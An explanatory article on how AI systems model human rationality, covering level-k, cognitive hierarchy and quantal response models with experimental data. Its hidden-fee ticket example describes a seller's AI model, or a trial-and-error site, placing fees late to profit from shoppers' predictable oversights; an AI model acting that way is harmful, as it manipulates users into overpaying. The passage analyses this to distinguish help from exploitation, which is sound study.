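# How an AI system's model of human rationality shapes whether it helps or exploits people

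## What does it mean for an AI to have a model of human rationality?

In artificial intelligence, a human model is whatever a system uses to predict how a person will act, given the person's goals and situation. A self-driving car needs one to judge whether the driver behind will make room for it, and a shopping site needs one to choose which offer to show first. Part of any such model concerns people's rationality, meaning how far ahead they think and how often they pick an option that is worse by their own standards. Economists and psychologists in behavioural game theory have proposed and tested accounts of this since at least the 1990s. Some AI developers borrow those accounts, while others train their own models on records of behaviour or use systems whose assumptions about people nobody has written down.

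The topic matters for AI safety because a system that can predict a mistake can prevent it, and can also make money from it.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what other people choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who set out together after a deer and lose track of each other. Each must decide alone whether to keep hunting the deer, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare, which one hunter can catch alone. Both would rather share a deer than have a hare each.

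The hunters are the players, and their strategies are hunting deer and hunting hare. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the hunter whose choice labels the row, and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner hunts deer | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts deer** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

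A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what that player expects the others to do. In this game, a hunter's best response is to match the partner, since hunting deer yields 2 rather than 1 if the partner hunts deer, and hunting hare yields 1 rather than 0 if the partner hunts hare. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. This game has two, one in which both hunt deer and one in which both hunt hare, and the payoffs alone do not determine which will occur.

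The hunter's best choice therefore depends on what she predicts her partner will do. If she thinks her partner will stay with the deer with probability *p*, hunting deer yields 2*p* on average and hunting hare yields 1, so she should stay with the deer only if *p* is above one half. The only difficult part is estimating *p*, which is a small model of another person.

Nash equilibrium assumes a model of human rationality. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) separates two of its assumptions: players choose best responses, and their beliefs about one another are correct (mutual consistency). People in experiments often violate both. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models drop mutual consistency by having each player assume that the others reason less far, while quantal response models drop exact best response by allowing players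 to make errors. The choice of model matters when dealing with real people, because the best response to someone who makes errors can differ from the best response to someone who doesn't.

### From what a person wants to what a person does

AI researchers use different terms for the same ideas. A reward function is a numerical statement of what a person wants, and roughly corresponds to a payoff. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) connects the two with a planner, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. In symbols, *p*(*R*) = *π*, where *p* now stands for the planner, *R* for the reward function and *π* for the policy. The planner includes all of a person's good sense and biases.

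A hypothetical shopper shows why a model of a person needs a planner separate from the reward function. She wants a concert ticket as cheaply as possible. Seller A lists it at $50 but adds a $15 fee on the payment page, for a total of $65. Seller B lists the same ticket at $58 with no added fee. If her planner accounts for every fee, she buys from B. If it compares only the first prices shown and misses the later fee, she buys from A and pays $7 more. Her reward function is the same in both cases, so someone who knew only that she wanted a cheap ticket would wrongly predict that she buys from B in the second case.

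A human model relates what a person wants and sees to what the person does. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) use two terms from cognitive science for the two ways to use such a model. Forward modelling predicts a person's choice from their goals and beliefs. Inverse modelling infers the goals from the choice, which requires some assumption about how the person turns goals into choices.

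Writers on AI safety sometimes use "human model" more narrowly, to mean a model used to learn what people value. The essay *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of a machine-learning model that predicts whether people will say yes or no to descriptions of outcomes. This system fits the definition above because saying yes or no is an action. The essay also stresses that what people approve of with limited time and information can differ from what they would want on reflection.

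### A formula, a network and an unstated assumption

Some models of humans are formulas that designers write down. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) describe one for a robot car that shares a road with a human driver. The formula assumes that the driver picks the plan with the highest weighted sum of features, including distance from the other car, nearness to the lane edge and progress down the road. The designers fix the list of features and the assumption that drivers maximise this score in advance, but an algorithm estimates the weights from recorded driving, so even this model is partly learned. Swamy and colleagues' version also assumes that the driver knows the robot's plan in advance, which they acknowledge amounts to mind-reading.

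*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists optimality and Boltzmann rationality among the most common formulas for how people's preferences relate to their behaviour. Optimality assumes that people always choose what is best for them. Boltzmann rationality is less demanding and assumes only that people are more likely to choose better actions. Skalse and Abate argue that every formula in common use is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match how people actually choose, because the real relation between preferences and behaviour is far more complicated.

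A developer can also skip the formula and fit a neural network to behaviour. For the same road, Swamy and colleagues describe a network that predicts the human's path from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's intended path. Training reduces the gap between predicted and recorded paths. The network doesn't have to represent what the driver wants, so designers don't have to guess how drivers think, but this approach has drawbacks. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer to learn a reward function when a system must carry over to new environments or when people need to interpret it. Also, once a robot acts on its predictions, it changes what the human does next, which can create situations that the recordings don't cover.

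Language models contain assumptions about people that nobody stated. A language model asked whether a person would rather have $5 for certain or an even chance of $10 will answer, even if its developers gave it no theory of how people treat risk. Liu and colleagues call the assumptions behind such answers an implicit model of human decision-making. Researchers have to infer it by comparing the language model's predictions with what people choose. Implicit assumptions can also enter through tasks that seem to have little to do with psychology. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of designing a mass transit system for a new city, a task that is hard even to specify without modelling the riders in some way.

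Systems that use what Swamy and colleagues call model-free learning are a borderline case. In this kind of learning, a robot finds out by trial and error which of its actions earn reward, without separately predicting what the human will do. A shopping site built this way could end up showing fees late because late fees bring in more money. Its page would then fit the shopper's blind spot as well as one designed by a psychologist. So an auditor who finds no human model in the code can't rule out that the site profits from people's errors.

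### One prediction, two assistants

Now suppose that seller A uses an AI assistant to lay out its pages, and the shopper has an AI assistant in her browser. Both assistants correctly predict that she will compare the first prices she sees and overlook a fee shown late. The seller's assistant puts the $15 fee on the payment page. Without her own assistant, she would buy from A for $65. Her assistant adds the fee to A's first price, so she compares $65 with $58 and buys from B.

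The two assistants understand the shopper equally well and differ only in what they are trying to achieve. *Thoughts on Human Models* makes the general point that a system with an accurate model of people is close, in engineering terms, to one that manipulates them, because a good psychological model also predicts which mistakes people are likely to make.

The outcome depends on each assistant's aim, but also on whether its prediction is accurate and what the rules allow. If both assistants wrongly predict that she adds up every charge, the seller's assistant has no reason to hide the fee and may as well cut the price. If the seller hides the fee anyway, out of habit, the buyer's assistant doesn't warn her, and she overpays by $7 even though her assistant is loyal. If both assistants instead predict her oversight correctly, but sellers must show the full price first, the seller's assistant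 can't exploit it.

Whether a model of human behaviour is safe or dangerous therefore depends on how accurate its predictions are, what the AI is trying to achieve, and what it can change in the person's situation. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, divide these factors slightly differently. They call an AI aligned if it aims to maximise human values and powerful if it knows how to affect the world to a great extent, and they count knowledge of how people will behave as a source of power. That is reasonable for a system with many ways to act. For a system confined to one web page, it is better to consider what it knows separately from what it can do, because a regulator can limit what the page may do without making the predictions less accurate.

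*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for human subjects, requires a faithful stand-in to reproduce both the spread of human choices and their underlying structure. The example of the ticket sellers shows why an accurate model needs both. A model might correctly predict that 40 percent of shoppers buy from A but attribute this to loyalty to A's brand. Its forecast would hold while the page stayed the same but fail once someone moved the fee to the front. A buyer's assistant that relied on this model would not think to move the fee.

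### Steering, help and exploitation

Steering means choosing what a person sees or is offered in order to influence what they do, for good or ill. Both assistants steer the shopper. Much ordinary design is also steering, since every page has to put something first.

Helping someone here means using a prediction about them in a way that leaves them better off by their own goals. Exploiting someone means using a prediction of their errors for gain in a way that leaves them worse off by their own goals. Philosophers usually mean something wider by exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone, and separates this from the innocent sense in which a chess player exploits a weak defence. In one of its cases, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Many would call that exploitation, but the hiker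 has made no error, because the water is worth far more than $1,000 to her. The narrower definition leaves her case out because a human model lets a seller take advantage of people's mistakes, and this seller is taking advantage of her thirst instead.

"By their own goals" rules out the easiest way to infer goals from behaviour, which is to assume that people choose what they want. Economists call the wants inferred this way revealed preferences. Under this assumption, the shopper's purchase from A shows that she preferred A, so no exploitation took place. Gorman and Armstrong object that people are often far from rational, and that irrelevant changes in presentation can alter their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine making the same mistake. It shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy, and concludes that they really like the product. A system cannot recognise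 that it has exploited someone if it assumes that people never make errors.

"Worse off" raises a different difficulty because it needs a baseline. Suppose the ticket is worth $80 to the shopper. Buying from A leaves her $15 better off than having no ticket, but $7 worse off than if A had shown the fee at the start.

| Value of the ticket to her | Gain from buying at A for $65 | Compared with no purchase | Compared with the fee shown first (she buys at B for $58) |
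|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $15 | $15 better off | $7 worse off |
| $60 | –$5 | $5 worse off | $7 worse off |

If the ticket is worth $60, she lost by both comparisons. If it is worth $80, the comparisons give different results, and a seller who prefers the first can truthfully say that she came out ahead. The comparisons also give different results for the desert sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the hiker is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a fair one.

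Researchers have used different baselines to measure benefit and harm. Gorman and Armstrong, in a model of a system that recommends videos, give a value of zero to whatever else the user would have done with the time, so a mildly pleasant video counts as a loss if a walk would have been nicer. Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, which measures how far a person's result falls short of the best one the AI could have brought about, as judged by that person's reward function. They admit that this has "no natural zero or default", and that an AI that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding that person's wishes. By that standard, the buyer's assistant is at fault if it catches the fee but lets her choose a bad seat. The situation before the AI arrived is no better as a baseline, because a seller who had always hidden the fee could automate the practice and would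 count as harming nobody.

The baseline that best fits the definition of exploitation is what would have happened if the same system had dealt with the same person without using its prediction of the error. In the shopper's case, the system would have shown the fee on the first page. Compared with that, she loses $7 whether the ticket is worth $60 or $80 to her. The comparison is harder when no page layout is obviously the plain one, because people can then reasonably disagree about how much the prediction cost her.

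## How many steps ahead do people reason about each other?

The deer hunter had to estimate the chance that her partner would stay with the deer. Her partner had the same problem, so she might also ask what the partner expected of her, then what the partner thought she expected, and so on indefinitely. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models assume that people stop after a few steps, and economists have spent three decades trying to measure how many.

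### The guessing game

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins the prize. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. If anyone picks a higher number, two thirds of the average is below the highest guess, so whoever made that guess would have had a better chance with a lower one.

The level-k model begins with a level-0 player, who doesn't reason about the others. Analysts usually assume that this player picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level-0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level-1 and guesses 22.2, a level-3 player guesses 14.8, and so on toward 0. The level-k choice is *a*ₖ = BR(*a*ₖ₋₁), where BR is the best response. In a large group playing this game, *a*ₖ = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

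In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play in a classroom for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) per round. In the four sessions where the target was two thirds of the average, the 67 first guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody picked 0. Almost half of the guesses were near 33 or 22, few fell between those clusters, and at most a tenth were three or more steps down. When the target was half the average, the clusters moved to around 25 and 12.5, as the formula predicts.

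The winning number in the two-thirds sessions was about 25, close to the level-2 guess. A player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to someone who stopped after two steps.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The guesses fell quickly, and in one session the mean went from 37.7 to 3.2. Nagel found no support for the idea that players were learning to reason further ahead. If we count steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common choice stayed at two steps, with 31 percent of guesses in round two of the two-thirds sessions and 48 percent in round four. The average they started from had dropped, and players kept going about two steps below it. Someone who saw only the last round of the session that fell to 3.2 could have mistaken the players for near-perfect reasoners.

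### Players who expect a mixture

It is odd to assume, as a level-3 player does, that everybody else is level-2. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Let *f*(*h*) be the true share of players at level *h*. A level-k player believes that the share is

*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)] for every *h* below *k*,

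and zero for level *k* and above. These players know how common each lower level is relative to the others, but overlook everyone who thinks as hard as they do.

The shares follow a Poisson distribution, *f*(*k*) = *e*^(−τ) τᵏ / *k*!, whose single parameter τ is the average number of steps. Level *k* is therefore τ/*k* times as common as the level below it. Camerer and colleagues argue that this ratio should shrink as *k* rises because working memory is limited and each further step requires all the earlier calculations plus one more. They also estimated the share of each level separately, up to level 7, but this improved the fit only slightly in four of five data sets.

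The best-fitting τ had a median of 1.61 across 24 sets of guessing-game data, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 for untested games. With τ at 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40 percent of the others to be level-0 and 60 percent to be level-1. Their average guess would be 40, so the level-2 player guesses 26.7. The table gives the same calculation for other levels, ignoring the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.

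| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The remaining 2 percent are at level 5 or above. In a cognitive hierarchy with these shares, the average guess is about 33.5 and the winning number about 22.3, so people who think further get closer to winning. Under level-k, thinking further eventually makes a player's beliefs about the others less accurate, and the level-4 player guesses far too low. Camerer and colleagues consider this a weakness of level-k, although they acknowledge that it fits the data about as well as the cognitive hierarchy does.

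The suggested value of 1.5 is only a first guess for a new game. *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, an earlier paper on the same model, estimated the value for 80 experimental samples, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.40. The share of players who think three or more steps ahead is 8 percent at the lower value and 43 percent at the higher one.

### Separating level-k from its rivals

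A guess of 22 in Nagel's game doesn't prove someone is a level-2 player. Two thirds of an average can't exceed 66.7, so a player might discard every number above that, assume the others choose at random from the rest, and guess two thirds of 33.3, which is also about 22. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, point out that the two ways of reasoning lead to the same series of numbers however many steps a player takes.

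One way to identify how a person reasons is to watch them play many different games. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players′ Models of Other Players*, used twelve games with three options each and gave no feedback. They looked for five types of limited reasoner and a sixth type with correct expectations about everybody. One of the five, the "worldly" type, best-responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players, and they almost completely rejected level-2 in favour of this type. But with only three options per game, players who reason differently often make the same choice, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford think the rejection may have been a mistake.

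Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment used 16 two-person guessing games. Each player had a range of allowed guesses and a target, and earned more the closer their guess was to their target multiplied by their partner's guess. In one game, a player could guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7, while the partner could guess from 300 to 900 with a target of 1.3. A level-1 player expects the middle of the partner's range, 600, and guesses 420. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner to guess 1.3 × 300 = 390, and guesses 273. A player who rules out the partner's unreasonable guesses (those above 650) and expects the middle of the remaining range guesses 332.5. The equilibrium guess is 210.

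Over 16 games, each way of reasoning produces its own series of numbers. Of 88 people, 43 matched one series exactly in at least seven games: 20 were level-1, 12 level-2, 3 level-3 and 8 equilibrium players. Nobody matched the discarding strategy that often. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 whole-number guesses, so luck can't explain the matches. This is the best evidence that some people reason the way level-k describes. But even with records of what information people looked up, Costa-Gomes and Crawford couldn't reliably classify 33 of the 88.

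### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game in which the steps of reasoning are easy to see. Each of two players requests between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels. The obvious request is 20. Someone who expects the other player to request 20 should request 19, someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on.

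In equilibrium, players randomise so that every request they use pays 20 shekels on average. Requesting 19, for example, pays 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player requests 20, so that chance must be 5 percent. The rest of the equilibrium column is calculated the same way. Arad and Rubinstein gave the basic game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who hadn't studied game theory, and two variants to other students.

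| Request | Steps below 20 | Equilibrium (basic and cycle) | Basic game | Cycle version | Equal-cost version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| 14 | 6 | 0% | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| 13 | 7 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
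| 12 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| 11 | 9 | 0% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

In the basic game, 74 percent of students requested 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45 percent in equilibrium. Arad and Rubinstein then asked the students, without warning, to explain their choices. Almost everyone who chose 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning, as did 77 percent of those who chose 17. Students who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed, and only one described four steps. The Poisson model fits these choices best with τ at 2.36, near the top of the usual range, which is plausible for a game that encourages this kind of thinking.

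The variants tested two reasons why people might stop so soon. In the equal-cost version, every number below 20 guaranteed 17 shekels, so a further step no longer meant giving up another shekel. Students still rarely went past three steps. In the cycle version, a player who requested 20 could also win the bonus, if the other player requested 11. This made 20 more attractive, and the share of students who requested 19, one step below it, rose from 12 to 47 percent. These students seem to have requested 19 because they expected more people to request 20.

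Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people stop reasoning because they don't expect others to take more than two steps. They connect this to most people's inability to follow nested thoughts such as "A thinks that B thinks that A thinks that B thinks". But they point out that a player can work from 20 to 19 to 18 while remembering only the latest number, so memory for nested sentences can't be the whole explanation.

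### Who chooses level 0?

Every level depends on the one below it, so the whole prediction rests on the level-0 player, whom the analyst makes up. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) note in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* that if level-0 players may behave in any way, the analyst can give them exactly the choices that people made, and the model fits perfectly without predicting anything.

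Arad and Rubinstein give a real example of the problem. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) made an assumption about where level-0 players go in a hide-and-seek game and found that many people were level 3 or 4. Penczynski (2011) later studied the arguments that players gave in the same game and found that the players had no common starting point, and that only a few reasoned more than two steps from their own.

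But in some games the starting point either hardly matters or can be inferred from the data. In the 11–20 game, 19 is the best response whether level-0 players all request 20 or choose at random. In the guessing game, Nagel could test whether people start from 100 instead of 50 by raising the target to four thirds of the average. If people started from 100, the highest allowed guess, every level would guess 100. The first guesses instead clustered around 67 and 89, one and two steps up from 50.

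These replies work for games with an obvious middle or top number. A driver approaching a junction has no such number, so a designer who models drivers by level has to decide what an unthinking driver does. If that decision is wrong, every higher level will be wrong too.

### Is depth a stable trait?

If a person's depth of reasoning were the same in every situation, an AI could measure it once and use it everywhere. Georganas and colleagues tested whether it stays the same across games with 116 students at Ohio State University. Each student played four undercutting games, in which a player could win $10 by choosing the number just below the opponent's, and six of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games. The table compares how often a student had the same level twice with how often this would happen if levels were random.

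| Comparison | Same level both times | Expected from random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games against all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level in one undercutting game therefore helped predict their level in the next. Levels in one guessing game barely predicted levels in another, and levels in one family of games didn't predict levels in the other at all. Tests of intelligence, short-term memory and reading emotions from people's eyes generally failed to predict levels too. When the researchers changed a guessing game so that one guess was best whatever the opponent did, few students chose it, which suggests that many weren't working out best responses. Georganas and colleagues think that people have several rules of thumb for games, and that level-k is one of them, which only some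 situations trigger.

Other experiments give more support to the idea that people's reasoning levels are stable. In Stahl and Wilson's data, 35 of 48 people kept their type on a second set of games, but a probability of just 15 percent for the old type was enough to count as keeping it. Camerer told Georganas and colleagues that in a series of 22 games, people's average level in the first half explained 37 percent of the variation in the second half. Those 22 games were all of one kind, so the result fits the pattern in the undercutting games.

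Instructions may also affect the results. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave their subjects long explanations and a test that required them to calculate best responses, and 49 percent of guesses then matched a type exactly. With shorter instructions and no test, Georganas and colleagues found exact matches in 14 percent. The longer preparation may have removed confusion or taught people to think in levels. Most people an AI meets will have had no such preparation.

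### Stakes and opponents

Alaoui and Penta (2016) proposed a model that could explain why levels vary. As Evans and Prokopenko summarise it, people behave as if they weigh the benefit of another step of reasoning against the mental effort it takes, and stop before the first step that isn't worth the effort. The benefit depends on the payoffs. Suppose that, to a player, the effort of the first three steps is equivalent to losing 1, 3 and 9 shekels, and that each step seems to be worth 5. The player stops after two steps. If higher stakes make each step seem to be worth 10, the same player takes a third.

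The model also separates how far someone can think ahead from how far they expect the opponent to think. In the 11–20 game, a player who expects the opponent to request 20 should request 19, whether that player can manage three steps or only one. The same request can therefore come from a shallow thinker or from a deep thinker who expects the opponent to be shallow.

The cycle version of the 11–20 game supports this distinction. Arad and Rubinstein assigned the versions at random, so the students who received the cycle version were presumably no worse at reasoning than the others, yet they took fewer steps. Georganas and colleagues had students play against someone chosen at random, the person with the highest quiz score and the person with the lowest. Some students changed their choices against the highest scorer, but neither their own quiz scores nor their levels predicted which students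 would.

This flexibility makes the model more realistic but harder to test. Researchers have to estimate mental effort from behaviour, and Georganas and colleagues warn that if a person's level may change without restriction across games and opponents, knowing it in one game doesn't help predict it in another. Alaoui and Penta's model does restrict how the level can change, in that higher stakes shouldn't make people think less.

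### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

Suppose an AI knows the results of the basic 11–20 game and has to predict what one new student will request. Its best guess is 17, and it will be wrong about two times in three. For a thousand similar students, it can expect to predict roughly what share will make each request. It can also play well without knowing any individual's level. Against the students in the basic game, requesting 17 earns 23 shekels on average, since 30 percent of them requested 18, whereas a player earns 20 on average when both sides play the equilibrium. The bonus doesn't reduce the other player's payoff in this game, but in other games an AI could use the same knowledge to gain at the other player's expense.

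But crowds are predictable only within limits. The small rule change in the cycle version would have ruined the AI's forecast. In Georganas and colleagues' experiment, the distribution of levels was fairly steady across the undercutting games, where level-1 players made up 28 to 33 percent. Across the guessing games, their share ranged from 37 to 71 percent. A developer therefore needs data from situations similar to the one where the AI will work, even if the AI only has to predict averages.

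An AI dealing with one person can start with an estimate of how people in general reason, then adjust it to fit that person. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, simulated a self-driving car that does this. A car that assumes one fixed level of reasoning for the other driver can make poor decisions if the assumption is wrong, so theirs assigns a probability to each level and updates it after every move. Suppose the car starts with equal probabilities for levels 1 and 2, and that a level-1 driver would slow down 80 percent of the time and a level-2 driver 20 percent. If the other driver slows down, the probability of level 1 rises from 50 to 80 percent. The car is estimating how this driver is behaving at this junction, so the method doesn't require the driver to reason at the same level in other situations.

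Such updating works only if different levels act differently. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games to measure how many steps ahead language models reason. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* gives an example in which two levels act the same. Two people have to divide ten coins, and neither gets anything if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player claims the remaining four, and a level-2 player, expecting a claim of four, claims six. An AI that sees a player claim six can't tell whether that player has thought two steps ahead or hasn't thought about the other player at all, no matter how many such claims it observes.

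## How do people's mistakes depend on what the mistakes cost?

Level-k players may think only a step or two ahead, but they make no errors in acting on that reasoning. A level-1 player picks the best response every time, whether it pays one cent more than the next option or a hundred dollars more. Real people choose less reliably when the options are close. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace this idea to experiments on perception. People asked which of two lights is brighter are seldom wrong if one is much brighter, but they do little better than chance if the two are nearly equal. Quantal response models apply the same pattern to payoffs. Players are more likely to choose better options but not certain to, so mistakes that lead to large losses are rarer than mistakes that lead to small ones.

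### The logit rule

The most common quantal response model is the logit rule, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, derive from random errors in judging payoffs. Suppose a person chooses between two options with expected payoffs π₁ and π₂. She sees option *j* as worth πⱼ + εⱼ/λ, where εⱼ is a random error and λ is a positive number called precision. The higher the precision, the less the errors matter. She picks option 1 if it looks better to her, which happens when

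ε₂ − ε₁ < λ(π₁ − π₂).

How often this happens depends on the distribution of the errors. The logit rule assumes that they are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, in which the chance of an error below *x* is exp(−*e*^(−*x*)). Write *d* for λ(π₁ − π₂). For each possible value *x* of ε₁, we multiply its probability density by the chance that ε₂ is below *x* + *d*, and then add up over all values of *x*:

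P(1) = ∫ *e*^(−*x*) exp(−*e*^(−*x*)) × exp(−*e*^(−*x*−*d*)) d*x*.

Substituting *u* = *e*^(−*x*) turns this into the integral of exp(−*u*(1 + *e*^(−*d*))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). Multiplying top and bottom by exp(λπ₁) gives the usual form of the rule:

P(1) = exp(λπ₁) / [exp(λπ₁) + exp(λπ₂)].

With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each option, so the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). The table shows how often a person picks the better of two options.

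| Precision (λ) | Payoff gap of 0.1 | Payoff gap of 1 | Payoff gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 57% | 95% | 99.99% |

When precision (λ) is 0, the person chooses at random, and as λ rises without limit, her choices approach an exact best response. Only differences between payoffs matter, so adding $10 to every option changes nothing. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so λ needs a unit, and a precision of 3 per dollar is the same as 0.03 per penny.

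The logit rule also implies that people should become far more reliable as stakes rise, but they don't always. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) note that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which choices remained just as variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. For such cases, economists sometimes use a power rule, which replaces exp(λπ) with π^λ, so that choice probabilities depend on the ratios of payoffs instead of their differences.

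### Three explanations for one formula

The logit rule can be derived from the effort of processing information as well as from misjudged payoffs. Evans and Prokopenko describe a person who starts from a default habit and needs effort to process the information that would move her away from it. She maximises her expected payoff minus 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far her choice probabilities have moved from the default. If the default gives every option the same probability, her choices follow the logit rule. The precision λ is then higher when processing information takes her less effort.

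A third explanation is that the person made no mistake. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that ε can also stand for something the person cares about but the analyst left out. Someone who buys the more expensive of two tickets a quarter of the time may be misreading the price, or may sometimes prefer that seller's seats. The logit rule fits both cases equally well, but only the buyer who misreads the price needs help. This ambiguity becomes serious when an AI uses the rule to learn what people want.

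### Responding to other people's errors

In a game, one player's errors change what is best for the others. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) accounts for this by proposing the quantal response equilibrium, in which each player responds noisily to the others and correctly expects their noisy play.

If one of the two deer hunters expects her partner to stay with the deer with probability *p*, she gains 2*p* − 1 on average by staying too, so by the logit rule she stays with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2*p* − 1))). In a symmetric equilibrium this probability must equal *p*, because her partner is in the same position and both have correct beliefs. When the precision λ is 3, one solution is *p* = 0.93. A hunter who expects her partner to stay 93 percent of the time gains 0.86 on average by staying, which is just enough to make her stay 93 percent of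 the time too. The other solutions are 0.07, where both usually hunt hare, and 0.5. When λ is 1, the only solution is 0.5. Hunters who err that often can't keep up a reliable deer hunt, because each one's unreliability reduces what the other gains by staying.

A level-2 player chooses the best response to mistaken beliefs about how others will behave, whereas a player in a quantal response equilibrium has correct beliefs but doesn't always choose the best response. Someone who wanted to help would need to know which kind of player they were helping. Telling a level-2 player how others usually behave could correct her mistake. The quantal response player already knows this, and would benefit more from a clearer comparison of her own options.

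Small errors can also build on each other. In an experiment by Capra and colleagues, which Goeree and colleagues discuss in their 2018 introduction to the theory, pairs of participants acted as firms and set prices between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sold one unit, while the other had to match that price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Each firm therefore had a reason to undercut the other, and the only Nash equilibrium was for both to charge 60.

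When the fraction was 0.2, prices averaged 68, but when it was 0.8 they averaged 121. A firm that sells 80 percent as much as its rival loses little by mistakenly charging too much. Once some firms do, higher prices become more profitable for the rest. The logit equilibrium gives an average of 128 for the 0.8 version, using a value of the precision λ that researchers had estimated in an earlier experiment with a different game. Nobody adjusted λ to match the new prices, so this is much better evidence for the theory than a good fit would have been.

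### Asymmetric matching pennies

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play a range of games once each. For every game, they found a version in which people behaved much as the Nash equilibrium predicts, then changed the payoffs so that the prediction failed. One game was matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The table gives the payoffs in cents for the changed version, with Row's payoff first.

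| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Row chooses Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the original version, Row received 80 cents for Top and Left instead of 320. In the Nash equilibrium, Row still chooses Top exactly half the time, even though the higher payoff should make Top more tempting. This is because Column will randomise only if Left and Right pay the same. If Row chooses Top with probability *q*, Left pays Column 40*q* + 80(1 − *q*) and Right pays 80*q* + 40(1 − *q*). These are equal only when *q* is one half, whatever Row's own payoffs are. The higher payoff changes Column's choices instead. Column chooses Left only 12.5 percent of the time, which makes Row indifferent too.

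In a third version, Goeree and Holt cut the same payoff to 44 cents. The next table compares people's choices in all three versions with the Nash equilibrium and with a logit equilibrium, calculated here by setting both players' precision to 3 per dollar.

| Row's payoff for Top and Left | Top: Nash | Top: logit | Top: observed | Left: Nash | Left: logit | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
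| 44 cents | 50% | 39% | 8% | 91% | 57% | 80% |
| 80 cents | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 85% | 96% | 12.5% | 30% | 16% |

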